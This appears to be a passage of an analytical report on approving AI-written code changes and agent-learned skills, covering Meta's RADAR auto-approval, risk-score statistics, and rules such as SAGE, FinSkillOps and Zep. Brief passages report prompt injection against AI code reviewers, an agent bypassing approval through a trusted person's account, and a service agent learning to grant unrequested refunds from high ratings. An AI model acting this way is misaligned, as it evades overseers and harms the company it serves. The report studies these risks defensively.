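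On 2 March, the benefit of a second review would have depended on what the reviewer knew. A colleague who consulted the same outdated wiki would probably have agreed with the AI tool's advice, and the record would have shown two approvals based on one mistake. A senior engineer who knew how the system currently worked might have objected. A senior engineer's approval can therefore add evidence only if that engineer has relevant information that the first engineer and the tool lacked.

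A second signature can also make both reviewers less careful, because each expects the other to catch mistakes. Suppose a reviewer working alone accepts 70% of good changes and 20% of bad ones. With two reviewers, each relaxes and accepts 85% of good changes and 45% of bad ones. If their errors are independent, both approve 72% of the good changes and 20% of the bad ones, so their two approvals are almost exactly as informative as one from a careful reviewer working alone. If the reviewers also tend to miss the same faults, the two approvals are weaker evidence than that.

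Reviewers' time is another constraint. PC Gamer, citing the Financial Times, reports that Amazon has laid off more than 30,000 people since October 2025 and quotes a long-serving employee who called the workload untenable. Amazon disputes that the cuts caused the disruptions. Either way, engineers who have to approve more changes in the same hours must spend less time on each.

Making a named person accountable for approving a change gives colleagues somebody to ask if it fails, and gives the approver a reason to review it more carefully. Employers can strengthen that reason through what they reward. Bishop (2026) reports in *Amazon rewrites its software engineering playbook* that in November 2026 Amazon revised its guidelines for engineers' roles to emphasise results for customers over how much AI engineers use. Accountability and rewards make a particular change more likely to be good only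 if they lead the approver to check something.

Accountability can still produce evidence over time, because a company that reliably records who approved each change can count how many of each reviewer's approved changes later failed. If it also planted known faults in some changes, like the errors proposed for hospitals, it could measure how reliable each reviewer's approvals are. Bashi can't do this for its 71 changes, because either Manji or an agent could have approved one that later failed.

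An approval would be more informative if it recorded what the approver had tested. The researchers could analyse suggestions for team rules from 171 survey respondents. A third of these respondents wanted evidence suited to the type of change, such as a trial run and a plan for reversing a database change. Another 15% wanted to send risky changes to someone responsible for the affected area. Under either rule, the reviewer would contribute something that the code and its tests don't already contain. When human review of a low-risk change wouldn't be worth the time, a company can approve it automatically, as Meta does for some changes, provided it records that the approval was automatic.

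## Meta's automatic approval of low-risk code changes

At Meta, some code changes go into use before any person has reviewed them. A system called RADAR (Risk Aware Diff Auto Review) selects changes that look safe, has a language model read them, and merges the ones that pass. The rest go to human reviewers. Adams, Banga and colleagues, who all work at Meta, describe the system and its results in *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (2026).

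Meta built RADAR because its developers were producing code faster than their colleagues could review it. In one year, the number of changes per developer rose by 51%, and AI agents accounted for more than 80% of the rise. The amount of code in each change roughly doubled. If both figures cover the same work, each developer was submitting about three times as much code as a year earlier. The share of changes that reviewers got to within 24 hours was falling, and some large groups had thousands of changes waiting.

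### The route from proposal to merge

Meta's RACER tool uses an AI agent to make routine code changes. For example, it might delete a function that no program uses any more. The agent follows a runbook, a set of prewritten instructions for one kind of task. RACER makes each change in an isolated environment, checks it and submits it. At the time of the study, RACER was merging about 3,000 changes a week, 59% of them without human revisions.

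RADAR first checks the source of the change, which here is the runbook. Over the previous 60 days, the runbook's changes must have caused no production incidents (serious faults that affect users), and people must have rejected or reverted few of them. The runbook also needs enough merged changes to judge it by. Meta permanently blocks some runbooks that have caused incidents or that work on sensitive areas. It also sets a daily limit, from 10 to 2,000, on the number of changes RADAR can merge from one runbook.

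RADAR then checks which code the change affects. It doesn't approve changes to open-source code, code covered by the Sarbanes–Oxley Act (a US law on financial reporting), or code for which Meta requires additional reviews.

RADAR next compares the change's Diff Risk Score, a machine-learning model's estimate of how likely the change is to cause an incident, with a percentile threshold. Runbooks with an established safety record get a threshold of P50, which admits the half of changes with the lowest risk. Other runbooks get P20, which admits the lowest fifth.

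If the score is low enough, a language model checks the code for safe kinds of change, such as removing unused code, adding tests or editing comments, and for signs of risk, such as a likely bug, a security weakness or extensive restructuring. RADAR accepts the change only if every part of it belongs to a safe category, the model finds no sign of risk, and it rates its own confidence at 8 out of 10 or higher. Adams and colleagues don't report how often the model is wrong at a rating of 8, and that rating doesn't mean an 80% chance of being right.

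The accepted change then waits for a set period before it is merged, and a person can still reject it during that time. The wait protects users only if somebody looks at the change, so it doesn't count as human acceptance if nobody rejects it.

A change that fails any of these checks goes to a human reviewer, so a false rejection only adds reviewing time. Meta can therefore make the checks strict.

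Changes from other sources take different routes:

| Source of the change | Requirement before any change qualifies | Risk threshold | Language model reads each change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed script | Approval of the script | None | No |
| AI-generated bulk edit | Review of the tool's settings | P20 | Yes |
| RACER runbook with an established safety record | Clean 60-day record | P50 | Yes |
| Other RACER runbook | Clean 60-day record | P20 | Yes |
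| Human author | Suitable role and experience, and a team on call | P5 by default | Yes |

RADAR checks each edit an AI system makes because the system may edit each file differently. A fixed script makes the same edit everywhere, so one review of the script covers all its changes.

For human-written changes, RADAR has two stages. The first lets the author merge immediately and has a colleague review the change afterwards. The second applies stricter criteria and can also waive the later review. People face a stricter threshold than AI agents do because a runbook repeats one narrow task, whereas a person might change anything.

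These are the usual settings, but each organisation within Meta can choose its own. One organisation effectively skips the risk score for changes from bots and relies on the language model's review.

### What the Diff Risk Score misses

The Diff Risk Score grew out of code freezes, periods such as the holiday shopping season when Meta stopped most changes to important code. Experts used to list the files that were too risky to change. Mockus, Abreu and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging Risk Models to Improve Productivity for Effective Code Un-Freeze at Scale*, calculated that these lists would have held back 27.3% of past changes, including 38% of those that caused incidents. A statistical model based on features such as past incidents and the number of files in the change would have held back 60.8% of the incident-causing changes, while holding back the same number of changes overall.

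Later versions use a language model that reads the change itself. Abreu, Murali and colleagues (2024), in *Moving Faster and Reducing Risk*, trained one on past changes labelled by whether they had caused an incident. A new change's risk score is the probability the model gives the "incident" label. Meta (2025) reports that the score let developers merge more than 10,000 changes during one major event in 2024, with minimal effect on its services. The company had found 19 uses for its risk tools by then.

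Adams and colleagues illustrate the score with a setting that flags 10% of changes and catches 60% of those that would cause incidents. The other 40% are among the changes that the score treats as safer. To see what this means in practice, take 100,000 changes and the incident rate in Abreu and colleagues' test data, 305 in 181,052, or 0.17%. About 170 of the 100,000 would cause an incident:

| Group | Changes | Would cause an incident | Rate |
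|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 10,000 | 102 | 1.02% |
| Not flagged | 90,000 | 68 | 0.08% |

About 99% of the flagged changes are harmless, and 68 dangerous ones get no flag. Not being flagged multiplies the odds that a change is safe by about 2.25, slightly less than passing the tests did for the invented bug fixes. Unflagged changes are very likely to be safe mainly because nearly all changes are safe. The 60% catch rate may be too high for older versions of the score, since the best model in Abreu and colleagues' tests caught 42.3% of dangerous changes when it flagged a tenth of all changes.

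RADAR's thresholds for AI-written changes are stricter than the one in that example. A P50 threshold holds back the riskier half of changes. At this threshold, Abreu and colleagues' best model caught 88.5% of the incident-causing changes, leaving 11.5% in the half that could go on to the language model. In their data, that would be about 35 changes out of 90,500, or one in 2,600. The data come from 2023, before AI agents wrote much of Meta's code, so the rate for current changes could be quite different.

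A percentile also measures only relative risk. If every change at Meta became twice as risky and the company recalculated the percentiles, half of the changes would still fall below P50. A team that wants to keep the actual risk constant has to watch the incident rate and tighten the threshold when the rate rises.

The score covers only part of what the promotion rule requires, because it estimates the likelihood of an incident but not its severity. Meta limits the possible loss separately by excluding areas such as financial code. Neither measure covers slower kinds of harm. Clumsy code like the code METR's maintainers rejected may never cause an incident, so a model that learns from incidents is unlikely to give it a high score.

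### A source's record as evidence

A reviewer's decision to accept or reject a change usually affects only that change. RADAR also uses past decisions as evidence about future changes from the same source. If reviewers accepted nearly all of a runbook's last 300 changes and developers reverted almost none, the next change is probably good too, even if no one has read it yet.

A record of earlier changes is useful only if the next change resembles them. A runbook that deletes unused functions does much the same thing each time, so its record is relevant. A general coding agent might write documentation one week and login code the next, and success with the documentation is weak evidence about the login code. A record also becomes less relevant if Meta rewrites the runbook or switches it to a new model, because a different system produced the earlier changes.

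A clean record can sound more reassuring than it is. If a source causes incidents at a rate *r*, the chance that *n* changes in a row cause none is

(1 − *r*)ⁿ

A source that causes incidents in 1% of its changes has about a 5% chance of a clean record over 300 changes. By the usual 95% standard, no incidents in 300 changes is therefore consistent with any rate up to about 1%. This limit is approximately 3 divided by the number of changes.

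A rate of 1% would be about six times the 0.17% in Abreu and colleagues' data. The table shows how long a clean record has to be before it becomes informative:

| Changes without an incident | Highest rate consistent with the record | Chance that a source with the 0.17% rate has such a record |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1.0% | 60% |
| 1,000 | 0.30% | 19% |
| 2,000 | 0.15% | 3% |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | Under 0.01% |

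Out of 100 sources that are no safer than average, about 60 would have a clean record after 300 changes. Requiring such a record would exclude very dangerous sources but wouldn't identify unusually safe ones. Identifying those would take at least 2,000 changes, and all of RACER's runbooks together merge only about 26,000 in 60 days. Adams and colleagues don't give the minimum number of changes that RADAR requires.

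Companies sometimes present short records as proof of safety. In *How we taught AI to approve pull requests (not just review them)*, Bates reports no production incidents after 500 AI-approved changes at Customer.io, a messaging company. That record is consistent with an incident rate as high as 0.6%, or about one in 170 changes. It can't show that AI approval is as safe as human approval unless incidents were more common than that when people approved such changes.

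Rejections and reverts happen more often than incidents, so they can distinguish good sources from bad ones sooner. If reviewers reject 3 of a runbook's 300 changes, its true rejection rate is very likely below 2.6%, which is enough to distinguish it from a runbook with a 5% rejection rate.

But automatic approval gradually removes this evidence. Once RADAR merges most of a runbook's changes, few people read them, so rejections fall whether or not the changes are still good. Meta could keep the record informative by sending reviewers a random sample of the changes that qualify for automatic approval. Meta would also learn how often reviewers reject work that RADAR would have accepted, which is the figure it most needs.

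### Why the low incident rate is hard to interpret

RADAR had reviewed 535,290 changes by the time of the study and merged 331,720 of them. On its busiest days it reviewed about 25,000. The changes it merged had one third the revert rate of other changes and one fiftieth the rate of production incidents.

With this many changes, the differences are too large to be due to luck, but selection can explain much of them, because RADAR handles only changes that already look safe. In Abreu and colleagues' data, the half of changes with lower Diff Risk Scores had about one eighth of the incident rate of the other half, so sorting by score would produce a large gap even if Meta reviewed both halves in exactly the same way. Excluding sensitive areas and favouring routine tasks would widen the gap further. The one-fiftieth figure is therefore good evidence that RADAR selects safe changes, but weak evidence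 that those changes are just as safe without a human reviewer.

Adams and colleagues give the incident rate as a share of the changes RADAR reviewed rather than those it merged. If the changes it didn't merge caused no incidents because most of them never went into use, the rate per merged change would be higher, at about one thirtieth of the rate elsewhere, but still very low.

Adams and colleagues concede that Meta didn't assign code changes to RADAR at random, that the mix of eligible changes shifted as the system expanded, and that other things may have changed at the same time as the threshold. They also acknowledge that incidents and reverts don't capture all harm, since engineers can fix a fault without declaring an incident.

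Despite this, they conclude that relaxing the risk threshold from P25 to P50 let RADAR approve more changes without reducing safety. Their figures don't establish either part of that claim. At P50, RADAR approved 60.31% of eligible changes, but they don't give the earlier rate. (The rate can exceed 50% because eligible changes are probably safer than average and some bypass the risk score.) The safety figures combine all 535,290 changes, so readers can't tell whether incidents became more common after the threshold was relaxed.

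The paper's only evidence about what human reviewers would have done comes from experts at Meta, who examined every incident and, according to a footnote, apparently concluded that a human reviewer wouldn't have caught any of them. However, the experts already knew what had gone wrong and were judging their own company's system. They also probably had few incidents to examine. If changes outside RADAR caused incidents at the 2023 rate of 0.17%, RADAR's total would be only about 18.

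Adams and colleagues report that RADAR reduced the median time to close a change by "over 330%", which can't be a reduction in the ordinary sense because a 100% reduction would bring the time to zero. DX's *what are code reviews even for* interprets the figure as 3.3 times faster, or a cut of roughly 70%. That is plausible, but Adams and colleagues don't give the actual times. They separately report that time spent in review, including waiting, fell by 35%. Both figures compare RADAR's changes with human-reviewed ones, which are likely to be harder and so take longer to review under any system.

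A fairer comparison would involve changes of similar risk. *58% of PRs in our largest monorepo merge without human review*, from the web-hosting company Vercel, comes close to such a comparison. At Vercel, a language model labels each change as high or low risk, and low-risk changes can merge without a reviewer. Developers reverted none of the 671 low-risk changes that skipped review and 2 of the 513 that people reviewed (0.39%).

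The normal revert rate at Vercel was 1.7%, more than four times the rate for reviewed low-risk changes. This supports the view that selection accounts for much of the difference at Meta, though an estimate based on two reverts is very rough. Skipping review seems to have done little harm at Vercel, but engineers could still ask for a review and may have done so when they had doubts, so the reviewed changes may have been somewhat riskier than those that skipped review.

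Meta could settle the matter by randomly sending some of the changes that pass RADAR's checks to human reviewers. Incidents are too rare to be a practical measure, because at RADAR's apparent incident rate, each group would need about 700,000 changes for an 80% chance of detecting a doubling in incidents. Reverts would be more practical. If, say, 0.5% of changes were reverted, about 4,700 changes in each group would give the same chance of detecting a doubling in reverts.

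### Whether human code review should end

RADAR leaves most kinds of risky change to people. Monperrus (2026), in *The End of Code Review*, argues that companies should go much further and stop requiring human review for the vast majority of changes. Monperrus, a software researcher at KTH Royal Institute of Technology in Stockholm, gives three reasons:

- AI agents can do everything that code review is for, more cheaply. They can find faults, enforce a consistent style, and explain changes so that colleagues know how the code works.
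- Having people review AI-written code doesn't work. Reviewers can't keep up with the volume, and they approve code because it looks right and the tests pass.
- Review has become too expensive for what it adds. Developers at large companies spend 10–15% of their working hours on it, and changes often wait more than a day, while agents leave fewer and fewer faults for people to find.

Monperrus would keep human approval for high-risk changes, new designs, and regulated code for which a named person must be accountable. An independent agent would review everything else and call in a person when it was uncertain.

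The second reason has the most support. Before Vercel changed its process, people had approved more than half of its changes without a comment and 18% in under five minutes. Some of those changes no doubt needed no comment, but the doctors who sent faulty drafts unedited show that approval can be careless even when the danger is serious. Such carelessness is a reason to doubt human review, but it doesn't justify trusting agents, which could easily miss the same faults.

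The evidence that agents review well enough is weaker. Monperrus offers no new experiment and relies partly on agents' high scores on SWE-bench. Those scores measure whether agents can write code that passes tests, and METR's maintainers would have refused about half of such code. Vaughan (2026) reports in *The End of Code Review* that the review agents tested on c-CRAB, a benchmark that tests reviewing directly, could together handle only about 40% of real review tasks. That is a serious objection to replacing human reviewers now, though the figure should be compared with the share of the same tasks that a typical human reviewer would handle.

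Monperrus proposes using several agents with different models and instructions, and requiring them to agree, to reduce the risk that they share blind spots. But in a survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders reported in *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026), 47% said their organisations relied on agents to review code that the same agents had written. CodeRabbit, which sells AI code review, sponsored the survey.

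Attackers can exploit an AI reviewer by hiding instructions to it in the code, which wouldn't work on a person. Monperrus acknowledges that nobody has a complete defence. Vercel limits the damage by removing invisible characters from the code before its model reads it, letting the model choose only between two risk labels, and never automatically approving changes from untrusted authors.

PyTorch, an open-source machine-learning library, also relies on knowing the author. In May, PyTorch (2026) announced plans for its own version of RADAR, limited to maintainers who could already approve changes to the same files. The project still refused to accept unreviewed AI-written code into its main repository at the time. InfoQ's *Meta Brings Code Review Auto-Approval More Mainstream with PyTorch GreenLight* (2026) reports that the system is now in use. Trust in a maintainer is good evidence only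 if the maintainer has checked the change, and an agent can easily act through a trusted person's account, as the records at Bashi AI showed.

Another objection is that reviewers consider things that have little to do with faults, such as whether a change fits the program's long-term design or invades users' privacy. Monperrus replies that ordinary review rarely covers these questions well, and that companies should deal with them through design reviews, written requirements and product monitoring. That is reasonable for companies that do those things, but in others, ending code review could remove the only time a second person considers these questions.

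Review also helps developers understand one another's code. Only 26% of the respondents in Kerner's report were very confident that they understood AI-written changes as thoroughly as human-written ones. Monperrus expects agents to write better explanations than busy colleagues, but admits that teams could lose informal conversations in which people pass on what they know. Those explanations also won't help developers who never have a reason to read them.

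Other critics accept part of the argument. Crosley, in *Agents Supersede the Reviewer, Not the Review*, agrees that agents can replace a person who reads code line by line for faults, but does not think they can replace the review itself. The blogger addyo, in *Agentic Code Review*, considers review more valuable now that code takes little effort to produce, and thinks the right amount depends on the team, because someone writing a program for a dozen users has little in common with a company that maintains a ten-year-old business system.

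Developers on GitHub don't seem to be giving up human review. Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, found that the share of merged AI-written pull requests with no human review fell from over 50% in mid-2025 to about 14% by early 2026, close to the share for human-written ones. But for 40.1% of the AI-written pull requests, the only human reviewer was the developer who had asked the agent for the work. Whether AI-written code gets independent review more often than human-written code depends on whether that developer counts as an independent reviewer.

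The best evidence that human reviewers improve risky code comes from Meta. *Code Reviewer Recommendation for High Risk Diffs at Scale*, by Paraspatki, Reznicek and colleagues, reports a randomised trial on more than 15,000 changes from the riskiest 5%. In one of the trial's two groups, Meta assigned each change an extra reviewer with relevant experience and warned authors who tried to merge without approval from that reviewer or another recommended one. These changes received more comments and revisions, and the share whose final version fell below the high-risk threshold rose by 9.56%, while review took only 0.45% longer.

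The trial measured predicted risk rather than incidents, so it can't show how many faults the extra reviewers prevented. Authors could also resolve the warning by adding a way to switch the change off, which reduces the possible loss without improving the code.

Human reviewers can miss faults in the risky changes sent to them. During Vercel's trial, one change caused an incident and had to be rolled back. The language model had labelled it high risk, and a human reviewer had approved it.

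## How AI agents decide which learned procedures to keep

Meta's coding agents follow runbooks prepared in advance. Other agents write their own procedures, often called skills, from past attempts at a task and read them when a similar task comes up. A skill is usually a text file that describes when to use the procedure and what steps to take, sometimes with scripts or reference files. Because what the agent has learned is stored in these files rather than in the model's weights, people can read it and delete it if it is wrong.

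Storing a skill is a promotion decision with lasting effects, because agents tend to repeat what they have stored. *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* (2025) found that when a stored task closely resembled the current one, the agent's output usually resembled the stored output, so stored errors spread to later tasks. Agents that stored only attempts that passed strict human evaluation did better than agents that stored everything.

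*Skeptic* (Sun, Deng and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated robot that tried to open a drawer, but its gripper closed on air. The control software reported only that the gripper had closed, and the AI model directing the robot concluded that something was blocking the drawer. The agent that assigns tasks then gave up on a second task with the same drawer because of this conclusion. With better information about the gripper, the same model opened the drawer.

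The original system stored a proposed lesson if a second agent could reproduce it from its description. Sun and colleagues also required the program behind the lesson to succeed in at least 8 of 15 trial runs. This requirement alone raised success across 60 tasks from 70.1% to 81.3%. But two runs of the original system scored 63.6% and 76.6%, so some of the gain may be due to chance.

Reuse also makes more checking worthwhile. If a procedure will run 100 times, the benefit of a good one and the loss from a bad one both grow about a hundredfold. Their ratio stays the same, so the promotion rule requires the same odds as for a single use, but each check is worth more because it covers all 100 uses. In the invented bug-fix example with *L* = 5*B*, reviewing a fix was worth about a third of *B*. An equally reliable review of a procedure that runs 100 times would be worth about 36*B*.

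Developers use many kinds of checks to decide which learned procedures an agent should keep. *A Systematic Survey of Agentic Skills* (2026) lists tests in an isolated environment, a second model's judgment, formal proof and human review.

### Asking the user to confirm a procedure

*EvoAgent* (Zhang, Jia and colleagues, 2026) describes an assistant for foreign trade that lets the user decide which skills to keep. After a session, a reviewing agent can read the conversation and propose a new skill or a change to an old one, but agents cannot save skills themselves. The server stores the proposal and shows the user every file it would write. If the user confirms, the server applies that exact copy, unless the skill has changed in the meantime. It keeps one earlier version so the user can undo the change.

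This procedure gives good evidence that the user agreed to the text. In an earlier release, only the user interface enforced this, so software that bypassed the interface could presumably have saved a skill without the user's confirmation.

The confirmation is weaker evidence that the skill works. Users can tell whether a procedure matches the way they do business, but reading it may not show them which other tasks it would disrupt. A user who has confirmed many good proposals may also stop reading closely, as the doctors with AI-drafted replies seem to have done. A skill can also name plugins for the agent to load, so even a short skill can change which tools the agent has. Each user has a separate set of skills, which limits the possible harm.

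EvoAgent's open-source version gives users little help in spotting a bad skill later. It labels skills from "Emerging" to "Expert", and these labels are meant to reflect how often a skill is used and how often it succeeds. But the recorded success rate starts at 100% and never updates automatically, because the signals needed to calculate it come from the company's private business systems. A skill that always failed could be labeled "Expert" if the agent kept choosing it.

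Zhang and colleagues haven't measured whether confirmed skills improve the assistant's work. Their 55 software tests check only that the confirmation process works. They report that EvoAgent raised GPT-5.2's score by about 28%, but that result came from a single run of an earlier business version, in which GPT-5.2 judged its own answers.

### Testing an edit on held-out tasks

Measuring a procedure's effect requires running it. The SkillOpt system lets a model revise an agent's skill document and keeps any edit that raises the average score on a set of held-out tasks. *SAGE* (Wang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) identifies two faults in this rule. First, an edit can raise the average while making the agent fail tasks it already solved. Second, if a system tries many edits on a small set of tasks, the best scores are partly due to luck, so those edits tend to do worse on new tasks.

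SAGE runs the current document and the edited one on the same held-out tasks and looks at the tasks where the results differ. Let *w* be the number of tasks that the edit fixes and *r* the number that it breaks. If the edit made no real difference overall, each changed result would be as likely to be a fix as a breakage, like the toss of a coin. SAGE calculates how likely chance alone would be to produce at least *w* fixes:

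*P* = Pr[Bin(*w* + *r*, λ/(1 + λ)) ≥ *w*]

Bin(*n*, *q*) is the number of heads in *n* tosses of a coin that lands heads with probability *q*. The developer chooses λ, the number of fixes needed to make up for one breakage, and the coin is fair when λ = 1. SAGE accepts an edit only if *P* is below a chosen level, *w* is greater than λ*r*, and the edit breaks no more than a set share of the tasks already solved.

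| Tasks fixed | Tasks broken | *P* with λ = 1 | *P* with λ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3 | 0.36 | 0.74 |
| 5 | 0 | 0.03 | 0.13 |
| 10 | 2 | 0.02 | 0.18 |
| 8 | 0 | 0.004 | 0.04 |

SkillOpt's rule would accept all four edits. At the usual 5% level with λ = 1, the test rejects the edit that fixed five tasks and broke three, because chance alone would produce a result at least that good more than a third of the time. The edit that fixed ten tasks and broke two raises the average as much as the edit that fixed eight and broke none. With λ = 2, only the edit that broke nothing passes.

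Wang and colleagues compared SAGE with SkillOpt's rule on five benchmarks with four models. In 19 of the 20 combinations, the edits that SAGE accepted broke a smaller share of solved tasks than those that SkillOpt's rule accepted, and in the other the shares were equal. With DeepSeek-V4 on OfficeQA, a benchmark of questions about documents, the share was 42.8% under SkillOpt's rule and zero under SAGE. SAGE's final scores were higher in all 20 combinations, by 8.73 points on average. Comparing results task by task accounted for 6.20 of those points, and the significance test added the other 2.53.

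These results support the paired comparison, but they leave some doubt about how SAGE achieved the gains. A rule that rejected every edit would also break nothing, and the results tables omit the original document's score, so readers can't tell how much of the improvement came from finding good edits and how much from leaving a sound document alone. The scores also lack margins of error.

A strict test will also reject some good edits. Suppose an edit fixes three tasks on average for every one it breaks, and 12 results change. At the 5% level with λ = 1, the edit needs at least ten fixes to pass, and it has only a 39% chance of getting them. Rejecting a good edit does little harm if the current procedure already works and the system can try again with more tasks.

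SAGE reuses the same held-out tasks for each new attempt, so a pass means less after many tries. The same problem arises when a developer submits many AI-written papers and reports only the acceptances. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their test controls the error for a single comparison, not for a series of edits.

Other systems require much less evidence. The system in *Teaching the Harness* (2026) tries a new skill on up to four tasks and keeps it if the estimated benefit is positive. Even if the skill fixed all four tasks, *P* would be 0.06 with λ = 1, so no result from so few tasks could pass SAGE's test at the 5% level. So little evidence may be acceptable for skills that can do little harm, especially if the developers test the complete library later, as they did here.

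### Protecting answers that are already right

FinSkillOps, a system that answers questions about companies' filings with the US Securities and Exchange Commission, has a stricter rule about breakages. It groups wrong answers by cause, such as using figures from the wrong year, and drafts a skill to prevent each common mistake. Ma, Tai and colleagues (2026), in *FinSkillOps*, promote the skill only if it meets three conditions:

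- It raises accuracy on questions that involve the mistake.
- Every correct answer in a protected set of questions stays correct.
- It never activates on a set of test questions where it doesn't apply.

Over twelve rounds, the system proposed 33 skills and promoted six. Five of the others failed the check on protected questions. One of them, Table Row Lock, stopped the system from combining figures from different rows of a table, which some questions require. Another, Multi-Hop Decomposition, improved answers to complicated questions by splitting them into steps, but it also split simple questions, which misdirected the search for evidence. Results on complicated questions alone would have supported promoting it.

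The share of answers that weren't fully correct fell from 20.0% to 12.5% on 200 monitoring questions. The protected check may not account for all of this improvement, because the team also changed how the system chose between skills and diagnosed mistakes. A separate comparison better isolates the check's effect. Without the check, promoted skills brought larger gains on the questions they targeted, but they broke three protected answers, and the overall score was 0.23 points lower on a five-point scale. On two public benchmarks, the difference was small enough to be due to chance.

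The system had previously answered 90 of the 120 protected questions correctly. A skill that breaks none of those 90 answers could still have a true breakage rate of up to about 3%. A skill can also meet the accuracy condition by luck, because any improvement counts. One skill reduced errors on its target questions from eight to five. Even if it broke no correct answers among them, SAGE's test with λ = 1 would give *P* = 0.125. FinSkillOps rejected this skill only because it broke a protected answer. Combining SAGE's test on the target questions with FinSkillOps's other two conditions would cover both weaknesses.

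Ma and colleagues had planned for a financial expert to review high-risk or unclear skills. No expert was available, so any skill sent for review passed by default, even though these skills most needed human judgment. A missing review is not evidence for or against a skill (its likelihood ratio is 1), so holding the skill back would have been the safer default.

### Building procedures from verified attempts

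SAGE and FinSkillOps need test questions with known answers. A company whose agents work on customers' accounts may not have any, and trying out a procedure could mean sending real messages or moving real money. In *Learning by Doing*, Chalef, Evans and colleagues (2026) describe a service from their company, Zep AI, that instead relies on evidence about the attempts it builds a skill from.

Zep records whether each attempt succeeded and how strongly the result was verified. The verification strength can be none, self-reported by the agent, or independent. Verdicts from a registered tool, an authorised person or an external system such as a test suite all count as independent, and Zep treats them as equally strong. It determines the strength from the submitter's identity, so an agent can't label its own opinion as independent.

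In Zep, only successful attempts with strong verification can support a new skill. One AI model drafts the skill and cites recorded events for each claim, and another checks the claims against those events. If two verdicts on an attempt conflict, Zep won't automatically promote a skill from it. Otherwise, by default, Zep promotes the skill automatically once it passes the service's checks.

Customers can require human approval for all skills or only for those that use tools they choose, such as a payment tool. This sensibly matches the evidence to the level of risk. The approval has to come from an authenticated person, not from a program's access key. That would help with the kind of problem Bashi AI had, though an agent using a person's logged-in account might still bypass this requirement.

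In Zep's scheme, verification is "strong" if the verdict came from outside the agent, even if the verdict is wrong. A thorough test suite, a hurried employee and a grading model whose scores a customer has chosen to import can all provide strong verification, although their likelihood ratios could be very different. Chalef and colleagues acknowledge that Zep confirms a verdict's source but not its accuracy.

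A learned procedure can also be wrong even when every attempt behind it was correctly judged a success, because those verdicts cover only the attempts. Zep doesn't run the procedure before promoting it, although customers can require their own tests. In one benchmark scenario, some tasks concerned songs that a user had "liked and downloaded" and others concerned songs "liked or downloaded". Zep combined successful attempts into one procedure that kept only one of the two rules, and the procedure then caused failures on tasks that needed the other rule.

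### How trust grows with use

Zep continues to collect evidence after promotion. Its trust value for a skill is the lower end of a 95% Wilson interval, a range of success rates that are reasonably consistent with the skill's record. For *s* successes in *n* strongly verified uses, with *z* = 1.96, the lower end is

[*s* + *z*²/2 − *z*√(*s*(*n* − *s*)/*n* + *z*²/4)] / (*n* + *z*²)

If every use succeeded, this simplifies to *n*/(*n* + 3.84). One success in one use gives 1/4.84, or about 0.21, and ten in ten give 10/13.84, or about 0.72.

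| Successes | Trials | Observed success rate | Trust value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 100% | 0.21 |
| 10 | 10 | 100% | 0.72 |
| 9 | 10 | 90% | 0.60 |
| 90 | 100 | 90% | 0.83 |
| 35 | 35 | 100% | 0.90 |

The trust value depends on the number of trials as well as the success rate, so a skill with 90 successes in 100 trials scores higher than one with 10 in 10. A skill with no failures needs 35 successes to reach a trust value of 0.90.

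Agents can use a skill long before its trust value is high, because that value only determines whether Zep labels the skill "established". Search results depend on a separate weight, which starts higher for skills with more supporting attempts and changes with each verified use. A new skill based on one success can therefore appear first in the results if nothing else matches the task. *Dynamic Agent Skills* (2026) warns that systems that judge skills by their later usefulness may admit harmful ones before they have enough evidence. A skill that can make payments should reach a minimum trust value or get a person's approval before agents use it unsupervised.

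A skill's good record may only mean that the work was easy, as with the records of code sources at Meta. On AppWorld, a benchmark of everyday tasks in simulated apps, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash passed 92.7% of attempts at its lowest effort setting without any skills. So a skill that had no effect would have earned a trust value of about 0.9 there after enough uses. Measuring a skill's contribution requires comparing results with and without it.

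Chalef and colleagues tested whole libraries of skills. A strong model, Claude Opus 5.5, attempted the tasks in three benchmarks, and Zep turned the successful attempts into skills. Three cheaper models then attempted the same tasks with and without the skills. The skills raised the pass rate in all 26 combinations of model, effort setting and benchmark, by 4.5 to 18.8 percentage points. On a benchmark of customer service at a bank, for example, Claude Haiku 5.5's pass rate at medium effort rose from 21.1% to 36.6%.

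This is the vendor's own study, and it mostly measures how well a cheaper model can repeat a task that a stronger one has already solved. The gain was 17.0 points on the banking tasks that Claude Opus 5.5 passed in all four attempts, but only 0.6 points on those it never passed. A smaller test with household tasks in a text-based game gives better evidence of learning. Skills from one set of rooms raised a small model's success rate in new rooms from 74.6% to 82.8%, and from 42.8% to 75.4% when the model started with a less relevant worked example.

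The study also can't show how well Zep's promotion rule works when verdicts are unreliable. Each benchmark's own program verified the attempts that became skills and later scored the cheaper models. If it wrongly passed an attempt, the resulting skill could lead the cheaper models to the same false pass. The experiments also didn't compare strong verification with weaker kinds.

The averages also include tasks that the skills made worse. On a benchmark of office work, the skills improved results on 73 to 94 tasks and worsened them on 14 to 32, depending on the model and effort setting. The library as a whole would easily pass a paired test that weighted gains and losses equally. Finding the skills responsible for the losses would require testing each one separately.

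### What a user's approval covers

Suppose a sales manager asks an agent to draft a quotation, and the agent includes a 15% discount because the customer has bought from the company for years. If the manager accepts it, that is good evidence that the quotation suited that customer. But if the agent then stores the instruction "offer a 15% discount", it will give discounts to customers who would have paid full price. A colleague who uses the same skill may also lack the authority to offer discounts.

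The manager approved one result, under circumstances that the manager knew but the stored instruction leaves out. Having the manager confirm the written skill, as EvoAgent requires, would provide better evidence, because the manager would at least see that those circumstances were missing. Even then, the approval would cover only the manager's own future work. Before colleagues use the skill, someone with authority over discounts should approve it for them, and the team should test it on other kinds of customers.

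Customer ratings can be worse evidence, because a customer may benefit from the agent's mistake. In an experiment in *Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025), a simulated service agent granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating. The agent's memory of such successes influenced its later decisions, and in one example from the paper, an agent offered refunds that nobody had requested. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) describes the general danger that agents will adopt a behaviour as a broad strategy after it earned high ratings under particular conditions.

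*Safety in Self-Evolving Agents*, a survey by Chen, Feng and colleagues (2026), states that evidence of an update's usefulness isn't permission to reuse it more widely. It also notes that harmless information can become unsafe when an agent applies it for longer, or with more authority, than its original circumstances justified. The discount is an example, since nothing was wrong with the quotation itself.

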